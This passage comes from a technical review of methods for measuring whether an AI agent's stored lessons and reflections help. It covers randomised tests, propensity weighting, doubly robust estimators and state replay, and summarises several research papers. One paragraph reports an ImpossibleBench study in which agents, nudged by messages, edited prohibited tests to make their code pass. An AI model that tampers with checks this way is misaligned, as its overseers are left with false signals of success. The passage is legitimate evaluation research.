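RBC measures a finished playbook, while *SpatialCraft* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures lessons as the agent collects them. The agent answers questions about images, such as how far apart two objects are, using tools that estimate depth or outline objects. It already attempts each training task four times to write lessons by comparing good and bad attempts. The system shows each lesson in two of those four attempts, chosen at random, so the test needs no extra runs.

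Many of these lessons belong to a skill, and the agent sees them only if it activates that skill partway through an attempt. Since nobody knows beforehand whether it will, the system decides in advance which two attempts may show the lesson, and looks up that decision only if the agent activates the skill. It then compares attempts where it showed the lesson with attempts where it withheld it, counting only those in which the agent activated the skill. The agent activates the skill before it can read the lesson, so the lesson can't affect which attempts are compared. Comparing attempts where the agent activated the skill with attempts where it didn't would repeat the mistake in Zhang's coin example, where the agent retrieved skills in exactly the runs that were going to succeed.

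For each task $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the success rate when the agent saw the lesson minus the success rate when the system withheld it. After $n$ tasks, the lesson's score is

$$U = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i}{2 + n}$$

The 2 in the denominator pulls the score towards zero when there is little evidence. Once a lesson has three comparisons, the system deletes it if $U \le 0$. If $U \ge 0.2$ and the lesson belongs to a skill, the system can write it into the skill itself.

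Three comparisons of two attempts against two give very little data. Suppose the agent succeeds on half its attempts at every task, and the lesson is eligible in all of them. After three tasks, a useless lesson has a 39% chance of a positive score and a 19% chance of scoring at least 0.2. A lesson that raises success from 50% to 60% has a 47% chance of scoring zero or below, and the system would then delete it.

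Even so, the randomised score worked better than the alternatives that Liu and colleagues tested. With GPT-5.4-mini, the full system answered 70.9% of questions correctly on RoboSpatial, a benchmark of robot-related scenes. Accuracy fell to 63.4% when a language model chose which lessons to delete, and to 66.2% when the system still randomised but scored each lesson by its average success when shown, without subtracting the success rate when withheld. On Omni3D, a benchmark of questions about three-dimensional measurements, the same two changes lowered accuracy by 4.0 and 3.1 points. These results are fairly direct evidence that comparing success with and without a lesson matters.

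The system scores a skill by comparing attempts that activated it with attempts at the same task that did not. It doesn't randomise its skills, so luck within an attempt can still distort the score.

### Lessons that work differently together

With a separate coin for each lesson, every estimate is an average over whatever else the agent happened to see. For a lesson $j$,

$$\theta_j = E_T\big[V(T \cup \{j\}) - V(T)\big]$$

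where $V(T)$ is the success rate when the agent sees the set of lessons $T$, and $T$ is a random selection of the other lessons. At even odds, each of the others appears about half the time. In deployment the agent may see all the surviving lessons at once, and a lesson's effect may then be different.

For example, suppose any one of three lessons adds 3 points, any two together add 10, and all three together lower success by 2 points because the prompt has become confusing. Each lesson's estimated effect is

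$$\tfrac14(3) + \tfrac12(10 - 3) + \tfrac14(-2 - 10) = +1.25$$

All three estimates are positive, so a rule that keeps every lesson with a positive estimate would keep all three, and the agent would do worse than with no lessons.

Pham and colleagues saw a similar but milder effect. Gemma scored 83.1 on ALFWorld with a curated playbook limited to 40% of the original length, but 75.9 with one that kept every block with a positive estimated benefit. The researchers attribute the lower score to blocks whose small benefits did not add up. Lessons can also depend on each other, and when the researchers pooled lessons from three playbooks, the curated pool did worse on average than the best single playbook.

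The simplest remedy is RBC's last step, which tests the final selection as a whole before deploying it. SpatialCraft has no equivalent test for its final set of lessons, although its benchmark results show that the system as a whole works well. A developer can also bias the coin toward showing each lesson, to make the test more like deployment. If each lesson appears 90% of the time, the agent usually sees most of the others, but each estimate needs about 2.8 times as many runs as at even odds for the same precision. To measure how two lessons interact, a developer can compare the effect of one when the other is shown and when it isn't. At even odds, this takes four times as many runs as measuring a single lesson's effect with the same precision.

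### Sometimes withholding the memory of a failure

A coin flip can also decide whether the agent sees all of its memory or none of it. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this in *VRL-Bench* with an agent that attempts the same task several times and writes a reflection after each failure. Before each new attempt, the agent was randomly assigned either to see its stored reflections or to start without them. The agent used GPT-4o-mini and made six attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks and five at each of 100 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from several documents.

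The researchers compared five schedules, withholding the reflections 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. All five shared the same first attempt, so their results could differ only on later attempts. On ALFWorld, the agent eventually solved 76.1% of tasks when it always saw its reflections, 81.3% when the system withheld them 25% of the time, and 74.6% when it never saw them. On HotPotQA, it solved 49% with its reflections and 50% without.

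The table gives differences in points with 95% intervals. The last column uses the share of tasks solved so far, averaged over all the attempts, so solving a task earlier counts for more.

| Comparison | Solved by the end | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: withholding 25% of the time, compared with never withholding | +5.2 (−3.7 to 14.2) | +3.0 (−3.2 to 9.2) |
| ALFWorld: withholding 25% of the time, compared with always withholding | +6.7 (−2.2 to 15.7) | +7.1 (0.9 to 13.3) |
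| HotPotQA: never withholding, compared with always withholding | −1.0 (−5.0 to 3.0) | +0.6 (−2.4 to 3.8) |

Only one of the six intervals excludes zero, the one for the 7.1-point gain on ALFWorld over an agent that never saw its reflections. The experiment therefore supports, on one benchmark and one measure, the claim that showing reflections most of the time is better than never showing them. It doesn't establish that occasionally withholding them is better than always showing them.

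Bai and colleagues also found that the agent solved different tasks under different schedules. On ALFWorld, it solved 15 tasks with constant reminders that it missed without any, and missed 13 that it solved without them. This is consistent with the idea that a reflection can keep the agent focused on a wrong explanation of its failure. However, the agent would also solve somewhat different tasks by chance in two runs of the same schedule.

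### Randomising in the middle of a run

Some lessons matter only at one moment. Bob's advice on merge conflicts, for example, would be shown or withheld by a coin toss after a conflict had occurred. We could then compare sessions with a conflict that got the advice with those that didn't.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) developed this kind of experiment for agents in *Knowing When to Intervene*. They adapted micro-randomised trials from health research, which repeatedly randomise small interventions for the same person. Their interventions were reviews and misleading messages, but the design would work equally well for a stored lesson. In τ-bench Retail, a benchmark of simulated customer service, a coin toss decided whether each action the agent proposed was carried out immediately or sent to GPT-6 Luna for review first. The reviewer could approve the action, replace it or ask the customer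 for more information. The score was whether the agent completed the whole task, so it included any effect that appeared many steps later.

An early review can change which actions the agent proposes afterwards, and those may also get reviews. The effect of reviewing an order cancellation therefore depends on what happens in the rest of the run. Sawarni and colleagues define the effect at a point with history $h$ as

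$$b(h;\pi) = E\big[Y_t(1;\pi) - Y_t(0;\pi) \mid H_t = h\big]$$

where $Y_t(1;\pi)$ is the final outcome if a review takes place now and the rule $\pi$ decides on all later reviews. If later reviews stay random, the coin tosses alone are enough to estimate this effect. A developer may instead want to know the effect of one review with none afterwards, or of reviewing every cancellation compared with never reviewing anything. The same runs can answer these questions too, but few of them will happen to follow the chosen rule. In a run with ten more proposed actions, the chance that none gets a review is 1 in 1,024. The researchers therefore add a statistical model of how the effect varies with the situation, and the estimate is only as good as that model.

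They checked the model by predicting the benefit of nine review rules for a GPT-5 nano agent from 2,280 randomised runs, then testing each rule directly in 456 new runs. Both methods gave positive estimates for all nine rules. The directly measured benefit fell within the model's 95% interval for eight of them.

Effects varied widely within broad types of action. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing the agent's time and calculation steps raised its score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing only the step that builds a timestamp from a date raised it by 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). A developer who looked only at the broad category might miss the larger effect. But Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 overlapping groups on this benchmark without correcting for the number of comparisons. Even if no review had any effect, about two or three of the 49 intervals would be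 expected to exclude zero by chance. The researchers recommend treating such results as candidates for a separate test.

The effect of a message also depended on its timing in ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems that includes some with contradictory tests. After each failed submission, an agent using Qwen3.5 Flash received either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibit. The harmful message raised the rate of detected violations by 3.3 points after the first failure (interval 0.6 to 6.1) and by 9.4 points after the fifth (2.9 to 15.9), when the agent had one attempt left.

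### When one task affects the next

The difference in means assumes that showing a lesson on one task doesn't change the outcome of another. Shared memory can break this assumption, a problem that statisticians call interference. Suppose the agent reads a lesson on Monday, succeeds and stores the run. On Tuesday the agent is randomly assigned not to see the lesson, but its search returns Monday's run, which demonstrates the same behaviour. The group without the lesson then benefits from it indirectly, so the measured benefit is too small. If the lesson is harmful, the measured harm is too small for the same reason.

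One remedy is to stop the agent from storing anything during the test. RBC does this by keeping its playbooks fixed during the practice runs. SpatialCraft does it in part. Its store stays the same for all four attempts at a task but changes before the next task, so new lessons may carry over advice from a lesson the system is still testing.

Freezing the store prevents interference but also removes any effect the lesson has on what the agent learns later. A developer can include that effect by running many copies of the agent, each with its own store, and randomly choosing which copies have the lesson. The sample size is the number of copies, however many tasks each one does. If success rates vary between copies with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, detecting a 5-point effect with 80% power takes about ten copies with the lesson and ten without. Running this many copies is expensive,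 but the test also captures delayed effects if it runs long enough for them to appear.

If the developer upgrades the model halfway through a test, the comparison stays fair because the coin flips put tasks from before and after the upgrade in both groups. Comparing last month's runs without the lesson to this month's runs with it would mix the lesson's effect with the upgrade's. The lesson's effect may also differ between models, so an estimate from the old model may not apply to the new one.

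Bai and colleagues found such differences when they compared three ways of writing memories after failures with retrying alone. They gave agents six attempts at each task in WebShop and in MiniWoB, a set of small web-page tasks. On WebShop, a version of Dynamic Cheatsheet changed GPT-5.4 nano's success rate by +6 points (interval −2 to 14) and GLM-4.7-FlashX's by −11 points (−19 to −3). Reflexion raised GPT-5.4 nano's rate by 16 points (8 to 25) but changed GLM-4.7-FlashX's by −4 (−12 to 4). A developer should therefore measure the effects of important lessons again after a model upgrade. Permanently withholding these lessons on a small share of tasks would allow their effects to be checked continuously.

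### The cost of withholding good advice

If a lesson helps, withholding it makes some tasks fail that would have succeeded. In the test for a rise from 60% to 65%, about 1,470 tasks go without the lesson, which means roughly 73 avoidable failures. Liu and colleagues saw a loss of this kind, as their agent scored lower during training, when the system withheld each lesson half the time, than in deployment.

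A developer can reduce the harm by withholding the lesson less often. If the developer withholds it from only 5% of tasks, the same test needs about 15,800 tasks instead of 2,900, but only about 790 of them run without the lesson, and the number of avoidable failures falls to about 40. This suits a service with plenty of tasks, but the test would take too long for an agent with few.

Some guidance should not be withheld at random in live use. Leaving out a rule such as asking before deleting a customer's records could do more harm than any estimate of its effect would justify. Developers can test such rules in simulated environments, where a failure does no harm, or by running the agent from the same saved state with and without the rule. The results apply to live work only as far as the simulated tasks resemble it. Developers can keep live experiments for lessons that are safe to leave out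 and whose value is in doubt.

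## Estimating effects from logs that already exist

A developer with months of logs may be able to estimate a lesson's effect without running a new randomised test. If the system showed the lesson on some tasks and left it out on similar ones, the developer can reweight the logged results to make the two groups comparable.

### Three conditions

Let $X$ stand for what the log records about a task before the agent sees the lesson, and let $e(X) = P(D=1 \mid X)$ be the lesson's propensity. Reweighting recovers the lesson's average effect under three conditions:

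- No unmeasured common cause: among tasks with the same $X$, nothing else affects both whether the agent sees the lesson and how the task would turn out.
- Overlap: every task had some chance of going either way, so $0 < e(X) < 1$.
- Correct propensities: the developer knows $e(X)$ or can estimate it accurately.

As in a randomised test, the lesson's effects must also not leak from one task to another through the shared store.

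A developer can check overlap in the log, but no amount of logged data can rule out an unmeasured common cause. The best protection is a system that drew its lessons at random and recorded the probabilities. The draw then depends only on the recorded probabilities, even if the log omits task difficulty.

### Reweighting the easy and hard tasks

Inverse-propensity weighting divides each logged outcome by the probability of the option that the system chose. A success on a task where the lesson rarely appeared counts for more, because it stands in for similar tasks where the agent did not see the lesson. For tasks with the same $X$,

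$$E\left[\frac{D\,Y}{e(X)} \,\Big|\, X\right] = \frac{E[D\,Y(1) \mid X]}{e(X)} = \frac{e(X)\,E[Y(1) \mid X]}{e(X)} = E[Y(1) \mid X]$$

The first step holds because the log contains $Y(1)$ whenever $D = 1$. The second step requires that there be no unmeasured common cause, and the cancellation requires a correct propensity above zero. Averaging over all $n$ tasks gives the estimated success rates with and without the lesson:

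$$\hat\mu_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{D_i Y_i}{e(X_i)}, \qquad \hat\mu_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(1-D_i)\,Y_i}{1-e(X_i)}$$

In the earlier example of a useless lesson that seemed to add 36 points, the agent saw the lesson on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones.

| | Logged successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks with the lesson | 72 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 90 |
| Hard tasks with the lesson | 6 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 30 |
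| Easy tasks without the lesson | 18 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 90 |
| Hard tasks without the lesson | 24 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 30 |

Both options now have 120 weighted successes out of 200 tasks, or 60%, and the false gain disappears.

A developer who weights by recorded propensities doesn't need to know which tasks were hard, as they would to compare success rates within the easy and hard groups. If the developer has to estimate the propensities from the earlier difficulty label, which is right 80% of the time, weighting does no better than grouping by that label, and 26.5 points of the false gain remain.

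Many systems never recorded their propensities. Strehl, Langford and colleagues (2010) addressed this problem in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, one of the origins of this approach to logged decisions. They studied contextual bandits, problems in which a system sees a situation, chooses one option and learns only that option's outcome. Their method learns from past choices even when nobody randomised them or recorded any randomness, and they tested it on two Yahoo datasets.

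Such a log is useful only if the system made different choices in similar situations, for instance because its rules changed over time. With agents, rule changes often coincide with a new model or a larger store of lessons, either of which could also affect the outcome.

### Two chances of being right

A developer can also train a model to predict how each task would go with the lesson and without it. The doubly robust estimator starts from these predictions and uses the weighted log to correct their errors. With $\hat m_1(X)$ as the predicted success rate with the lesson and $\hat e(X)$ as the estimated propensity,

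$$\hat\mu_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\hat m_1(X_i) + \frac{D_i\,\big(Y_i - \hat m_1(X_i)\big)}{\hat e(X_i)}\right]$$

The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right. In the running example, the correct predictions are 90% for easy tasks and 30% for hard ones. A developer might mistakenly predict the raw success rate of 78% for every task, or assume a propensity of 50% for every task. The table shows the resulting estimates of the success rate with the lesson, which is actually 60%.

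| | Propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 (correct) | Propensity of 0.5 for every task (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of 90% and 30% (correct) | 60% | 60% |
| Prediction of 78% for every task (wrong) | 60% | 78% |

If the developer makes the same two mistakes for tasks without the lesson, the estimate there is 42% and the false 36-point gain returns. In general, the bias is

$$E\left[\left(1 - \frac{e(X)}{\hat e(X)}\right)\big(\hat m_1(X) - m_1(X)\big)\right]$$

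where $m_1(X)$ is the true success rate with the lesson. Because the two errors multiply, small errors in both do little harm. If the ratio $e/\hat e$ is within 10% of one and the predictions are within 5 points, the bias is at most half a point. But an unmeasured common cause can make both parts wrong, since the developer fits both to the same confounded log.

Good predictions also reduce noise. For 200 tasks like those in the example, the standard error of the lesson's estimated effect is 13.7 points with weighting alone and 6.8 points with the doubly robust estimator, if its predictions are correct. A coin-toss test of the same size, analysed within the easy and hard groups, would have a standard error of 5.5 points.

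Statisticians developed doubly robust estimation for missing data in the 1990s. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) applied it to contextual bandits in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*. They reported that it consistently beat existing methods in their experiments, though later results have been more mixed.

### When one record dominates

An estimator can be right on average and still be badly wrong on a particular log. Suppose the lesson had a propensity of 50% on 990 of a log's 1,000 tasks and 1% on the other ten. There is about a 10% chance that the lesson appeared on at least one of those ten. If it appeared on exactly one, that record has a weight of 100, and a success there adds 10 points to the estimated success rate. But the ten tasks make up only 1% of the log, so they can change the true rate by at most one point.

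The effective sample size is a useful warning sign:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of the $i$-th record with the lesson. If the agent saw the lesson on 495 of the ordinary tasks and one of the rare ones, the log has 496 such records, but their effective sample size is 99.

The developer can cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. The developer can also drop tasks with extreme propensities, but the estimate then covers the lesson's effect only on tasks where both options had a reasonable chance of being chosen.

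### Options the agent never tried

If an agent always picks the same lesson for some kind of task, every alternative has a propensity of zero, and the log will contain no results for the alternatives to reweight, however long it grows. If the agent never picks a lesson for kinds of task that make up 30% of the total, that lesson's success rate across all tasks is uncertain by 30 percentage points, because those tasks might all have succeeded with it or all have failed.

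The doubly robust estimator still produces an estimate for those tasks, but only by extrapolating from tasks where the agent saw the lesson, and it has no records to correct the predictions.

### Which probability to use

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an agent's choices often vary even if nobody planned an experiment. Some providers report the probability of each token the model writes, but that probability is generally not the lesson's propensity.

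Suppose an agent loads a skill by writing its name, and the model gives that name a probability of 90%. The search is partly random and offers the skill on only half of such tasks, and a length limit cuts the loaded text from the prompt 20% of the time. If these steps are independent, the probability that the whole system puts the lesson in the prompt is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8$, or 36%. The model's 90% is only the probability of loading the skill once the search has offered it.

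Token probabilities can mislead in other ways:

- If the system always takes the most likely word, a word that the model rates at 60% appears every time.
- If the agent reasons before it chooses, its final choice may look almost certain given that reasoning, even though another equally likely line of reasoning would have led to a different choice.
- The probability of an exact reply is far too small to use as a weight. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of less than one in a billion.

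For written replies, a developer usually needs the probability that a reply has some feature, such as advice to run the tests first. Many different replies can share that feature.

### Logging what the system could have shown

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) build on this idea in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, which covers chatbots and recommendation systems. They propose logging at least one item the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely it was to be shown relative to the item that was, so that each interaction becomes a tiny experiment with one participant.

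The same approach would work for a system that picks one of two candidate lessons at random. Suppose a developer wants to know whether lessons that recommend running the tests first are better than other lessons. In an invented log of 300 tasks, that advice makes no difference.

| Candidate lessons | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both recommend testing first | 100 easy | 90% |
| One does, and a coin toss picks which the agent sees | 100 medium | 60% |
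| Neither does | 100 hard | 30% |

Comparing all the tasks by which lesson the agent saw gives 80% with the advice and 40% without it. Athey and colleagues keep only the pairs that differ. If $V$ is 1 when the lesson shown has the feature, and $V^N$ is 1 when the lesson not shown has it, the effect with equal odds is

$$\tau = E[Y \mid V=1, V^N=0] - E[Y \mid V=0, V^N=1]$$

In the example, both terms are 60%, which correctly gives an effect of zero. The developer doesn't need to measure difficulty, because the coin toss didn't depend on it. When the odds are unequal, the developer weights each outcome based on the probability of the option shown.

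The paper describes three kinds of data that make this possible.

| Data available | How to find the weight |
|---|---|
| Logged probabilities | Use the recorded probability of the option shown |
| Logged alternative exposures | Count how often the feature appears among several items drawn by the same random process |
| An algorithm that the analyst can query again | Run it on the original input until there are enough draws |

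Estimating the probability $p$ by counting over a small number of alternatives biases the weights upwards, because the average of $1/p$ over noisy estimates is higher than $1/p$ at the true value. If the developer drops tasks where either side has a probability below 10%, keeping this bias under 5% takes about 180 alternatives per task. A simple correction reduces this to roughly 14.

Athey and colleagues avoid the bias when they can query the algorithm again. They run it until the feature value that the user saw has come up $r$ times. If that takes $T$ runs, $T/r$ is an unbiased estimate of the inverse probability. They suggest an $r$ of five to ten. With $r = 5$ and a probability of 10%, this takes 50 runs on average.

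The alternatives have to come from the same random process as the item shown, with the same model version, prompt and sampling settings. A search engine's fixed second choice would not qualify if it could never have been shown instead of the first. The paper suggests checking that, among tasks where the feature appears in 30% of the repeated draws, about 30% of the items shown had it.

A placebo test can also reveal confounding in an ordinary comparison. A lesson the agent didn't see cannot have affected the outcome, so if it still predicts success after controlling for the lesson shown, something else must explain the link. In the example, among tasks where the agent saw the advice, success was 90% if the unseen lesson also contained it and 60% if not.

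The method estimates the combined effect of a feature and whatever tends to accompany it in the items the system produces. For example, if lessons that recommend testing also tend to be longer, the estimate includes any effect of length. Athey and colleagues prove their results mathematically and illustrate them with a constructed example about loan requests, so their paper doesn't show how well the method works on agents' logs.

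### Combining a log with a small experiment

Sometimes an unmeasured factor affects both the choice and the outcome, and no reweighting of the log can remove the resulting bias. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) consider this case in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, which compares language models that users chose for themselves. A user who likes short summaries may pick a model known for them and also rate its summaries more highly than other users would. The log would then overstate how well the model suits everyone else.

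Their design uses three sources: the large confounded log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that regenerates each model's output for past requests. The experiment supplies a scoring rule, the average rating of an output $m$ for a request $x$:

$$r(x,m) = E[Y \mid X=x, M=m, \text{experiment}]$$

The value of model $a$ on that request is then the average score of the outputs that the simulator generates for it:

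$$q(x,a) = E_{M \sim \text{sim}(x,a)}\big[r(x,M)\big]$$

The experiment and the simulator are enough to identify this value. The comparison is valid without the log, but the log can make the estimate more precise.

The proof assumes that the simulator produces the same distribution of outputs as real use, and that the experiment covers the same kinds of output. Ratings must mean the same thing in every source, and the experiment's requests must represent the target population. The proof also assumes that the choice of model affects the rating only through the output, and that users' unrecorded traits do not affect the output once the request and the model are fixed. Jin and Syrgkanis point out that this last assumption generally fails when people and models interact over several rounds, so the proof does not apply to many agent tasks.

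The researchers tested six ways of combining the data on 48 news articles and 20 summarising systems, with language models as judges. The table shows the average loss in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from using the estimates to choose a system instead of using the best system for each article.

| Data used for scoring | 20 randomised records | 200 randomised records |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment only, tested alongside the smaller log | 0.0170 | 0.0121 |
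| Best method using a log of 2,000 records | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Experiment only, tested alongside the larger log | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Best method using a log of 20,000 records | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when the experiment was tiny, but with 200 randomised records the experiment did about as well without it. These differences are small, and both the log and the experiment were artificial samples from one fixed collection of summaries.

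The doubly robust correction had mixed results. When Jin and Syrgkanis predicted scores from the log alone, correcting the predictions with 800 randomised records lowered the typical error in a system's estimated value from 0.048 to 0.031. When they predicted scores from only 100 randomised records, the correction raised the error from 0.109 to 0.250. Those 100 records were spread over 20 systems, so each system had only about five, and each record's correction was multiplied by 20.

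A test on software fixes showed that a method can also learn the wrong features from a log. One method used the log to learn a compact description of each fix, then used the experiment to learn how to score it. It did well when the score depended on qualities such as a fix's size and focus, but fell clearly behind when the score depended mainly on whether the fix worked.

### Advertising without logged probabilities

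Large advertising systems, like agents with several layers of search and filtering, often have no single probability to log, because auctions, audience rules and stored results all affect which advertisement a person sees. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) at Meta evaluated new ranking rules without these probabilities.

They trained a model to predict clicks and applied it to the advertisements each new rule would have chosen. They also trained a classifier to tell whether a choice came from the old rule or a new one, and used its outputs to estimate the missing weights. In simulations with little overlap, weighting alone identified the best of up to six rules 60% of the time, unweighted click predictions did so 67% of the time, and weighted predictions with a doubly robust correction did so 90% of the time.

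On real traffic, the combined method picked the best of five rules only 44% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The rules were nearly tied, and the estimated order of the top two reversed in 24 of 50 samples of the data. Malmir and colleagues conclude that these rules needed a live randomised test. They also show that more data cannot remove the error from choices the old system never made.

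The study supports using a prediction model and checking overlap when propensities are missing, but it doesn't establish that this would work for agents. Its analysis assumes that a given person is equally likely to click a given advertisement whichever rule selected it. A lesson can influence dozens of later actions, and its effect may depend on the other lessons in the prompt and the state of the run. Advertising logs record clicks directly, whereas an agent's log may contain a language model's mistaken judgement of success, and reweighting would carry that mistake into the estimate.

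## Replaying decisions to see what would have happened otherwise

Reweighting can compare two options only if the log has results for both. If a developer can return an agent to the point where it made a choice, the agent can try the option it passed over and produce the missing result. Engineers call this replay, but they also use the word for two practices in which the agent never tries the alternative.

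### Three practices called replay

Learning systems often "replay" old experience by feeding it back to the learner, as when an agent reads its past successes or a training method reuses successful solutions. A developer can also propose a new rule for choosing what to try and have the system look up the recorded outcomes of the choices that rule would have made. Finally, a developer can save the state of a run, restore it later, and have the agent do something else from there.

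| Practice | What runs again | What it can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding old successes back | Nothing | Nothing |
| Looking up recorded results | Only the rule that picks among recorded attempts | Choices whose outcomes are in the record |
| Restoring a saved state | The agent, from that point on | Any action the agent can take there |

Feeding an agent its own old successes is success copying, with all the problems described earlier. Looking up recorded results takes very little work, but it can test only what the record covers.

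### Searching a recorded history

Google's *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded results to improve how an agent searches for solutions to hard problems, such as making a program run faster. The agent makes hundreds of attempts. Each attempt either starts a new branch or continues from the latest attempt on an existing one, and a program scores the result. A piece of code called the exploration policy determines which branches to extend, how many attempts to run at once and when to stop.

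After each live round, a language model writes three revised versions of the policy, and the system tests them and the current version on every stored search. When a policy picks a branch, the system reveals the next recorded attempt on that branch and its score. Policies get a higher replay score for reaching good results in few attempts and for running attempts in parallel. The best-scoring version controls the next live round.

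If a policy continues a branch that the original search abandoned, the record has no further results to replay. Suppose the original search made five attempts on branch A, reaching a score of 60, and dropped branch B after one attempt that scored 40. A new policy that would have persisted with B gets no credit for it, even if the next attempt would have scored 90. The system also measures quality as a share of the best score in the record. Replay can therefore identify a more efficient way to reach a known result, but not a way to reach a better one.

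The recorded attempts may mislead too. The record holds one outcome for each attempt, so a lucky attempt succeeds every time a policy reaches it. The agent is also instructed to read earlier attempts before proposing a new one, so it might have written different programs if a policy had visited the branches in a different order.

The live rounds are therefore the real test. Zheng and colleagues compared Dream-RSI with an otherwise identical version that kept its starting policy throughout. One task was to write a fast program for the lasso, a statistical method for selecting useful variables.

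| Model | Exploration policy | Agent calls | Average running time on six test datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fixed | 550 | 3,587 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Revised using replay | 317 | 2,931 ms |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Fixed | 3,200 | 2,517 ms |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Revised using replay | 1,879 | 2,351 ms |

Revising the policy reduced calls by about 40% with both models. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average running time improved only because of one large dataset, and the program was slower on the other five. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the program was faster on five of the six datasets.

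The paper and Business Standard also report a much larger reduction, with up to 162 times fewer calls. That figure compares the 317 calls with 51,200 by SimpleTES, another system that used a different model, so it does not isolate the reduction due to replay.

On two tasks that involved writing code for graphics processors, Dream-RSI matched the fixed policy's performance with 1.8 and 2.4 times fewer attempts. On two others, it achieved 1.4 and 2.1 times the performance with a similar number of attempts. It beat the fixed policy on one of three mathematics problems, tied on another and did slightly worse on the third. Each result is a single figure without an uncertainty interval, and the attempt counts leave out the work of the model that rewrites the policy.

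Another test is consistent with the concern about missing branches. On one of the graphics tasks, the system reached a performance of 1.90 after 786 calls when it tested policies on all its stored searches. When it used only the latest search, it stopped after 430 calls and reached 1.59. Zheng and colleagues suggest that fitting a policy to a single record can make it explore too cautiously. Live rounds help correct this by adding new branches to the record, but only in the parts of the search that the chosen policy explores.

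### What a replay needs to identify an effect

Identified replay is replay whose design and stated assumptions are enough to recover a named causal effect. For an agent at a point with history $h$, the effect of action $a$ compared with an alternative $a^0$ is

$$\Delta(h,a) = E[Y \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a), \mu] - E[Y \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a^0), \mu]$$

Here $Y$ is the final score, $\mu$ is the agent that finishes the run, and "do" means that the agent carries out the action. Estimating this effect has four requirements:

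- Faithful restoration: both branches start from the same files, tools and hidden settings.
- A defined alternative: a lesson may help compared with no lesson but not compared with another lesson, so the developer has to say which comparison they mean.
- The same continuation: the same model, prompt and store of lessons finish both branches.
- Suitable randomness: each branch gets fresh random draws, or the two branches share draws in a way that leaves each branch's own chances unchanged.

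The developer also has to run the original action again. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success from some point, whichever of two actions it takes. The developer collects runs that failed, restores each one to that point and tries the other action. Half of the new runs succeed, so the alternative appears to add 50 percentage points. Repeating the original action would also succeed half the time, which shows that the two actions are equally good.

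To measure a lesson's effect, the developer restores the state from just before the agent would read the lesson, then runs the agent from that state with and without it. Deleting the lesson later could miss part of its effect, because the agent may already have acted on it and changed files.

### Checking the restored state

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) propose that researchers publish a "replay certificate" alongside any claim about why an agent failed. The certificate would report how often restored runs match a reference run under a fixed test procedure. They found several methods that rerun agents from an earlier point, but no such rate reported for any of them.

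Their test shows why restoration needs checking. They saved 24 states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes failed at random, restored each state five times, and ran a fixed program from each copy instead of a language model. The saved data was identical in every copy.

| Tool failure rate | States where the copies agreed with each other | States where they differed from the original run | States that still differed after a fix |
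|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| 20% | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The saved state did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers, so tools failed at different steps after a restore. Comparing the copies could not reveal this because they all started from the same position. Saving and restoring that position as well fixed the problem.

A developer who wants to explain one particular failure may need the restored run to repeat the original exactly, but estimating an average effect only requires the restored runs to have the same chances of each outcome as the original. The mismatch rates in this test were close to what independent random draws would produce, so an average effect might have been unaffected. But five copies that all have the same tool failures don't provide five independent samples.

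The final grades matched in every case, so the experiment found a fault in restoration but did not show that it would lead to a wrong conclusion about an agent. Exact repetition may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest comparing the distribution of many restored runs with that of many reference runs.

### Calibrated counterfactual replay

Replaying every decision would take a lot of compute. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) replay only some decisions and predict the results for the rest. Their agent answers questions by searching for passages, reading them and checking claims. A run scores 1 only if the agent gives the right answer and cites the complete set of supporting evidence. Meng, Sun and colleagues use the results to train the model's weights, but the same method could estimate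 the effects of stored lessons.

Each round of training has six steps:

1. Run the current agent on a batch of questions and save the state before every action.
2. Predict each action's credit $d$, meaning its effect on the final score, with a model trained on earlier replays.
3. Give each action a probability $q$ of being replayed, with a minimum of 5%. Actions get a higher probability if their predictions are uncertain, their errors would strongly affect training, or they are cheap to replay.
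4. Toss a coin with probability $q$ for each action. If it comes up heads, restore the saved state twice, run the original action in one copy and an alternative in the other, and let the same agent finish both.
5. Correct the predictions using the differences in final score.
6. Update the model once and start again with the new version.

With $D$ as the difference in score between the two branches, and $S$ equal to 1 if the system replayed the action and 0 otherwise, the corrected credit is

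$$\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}(D - d)$$

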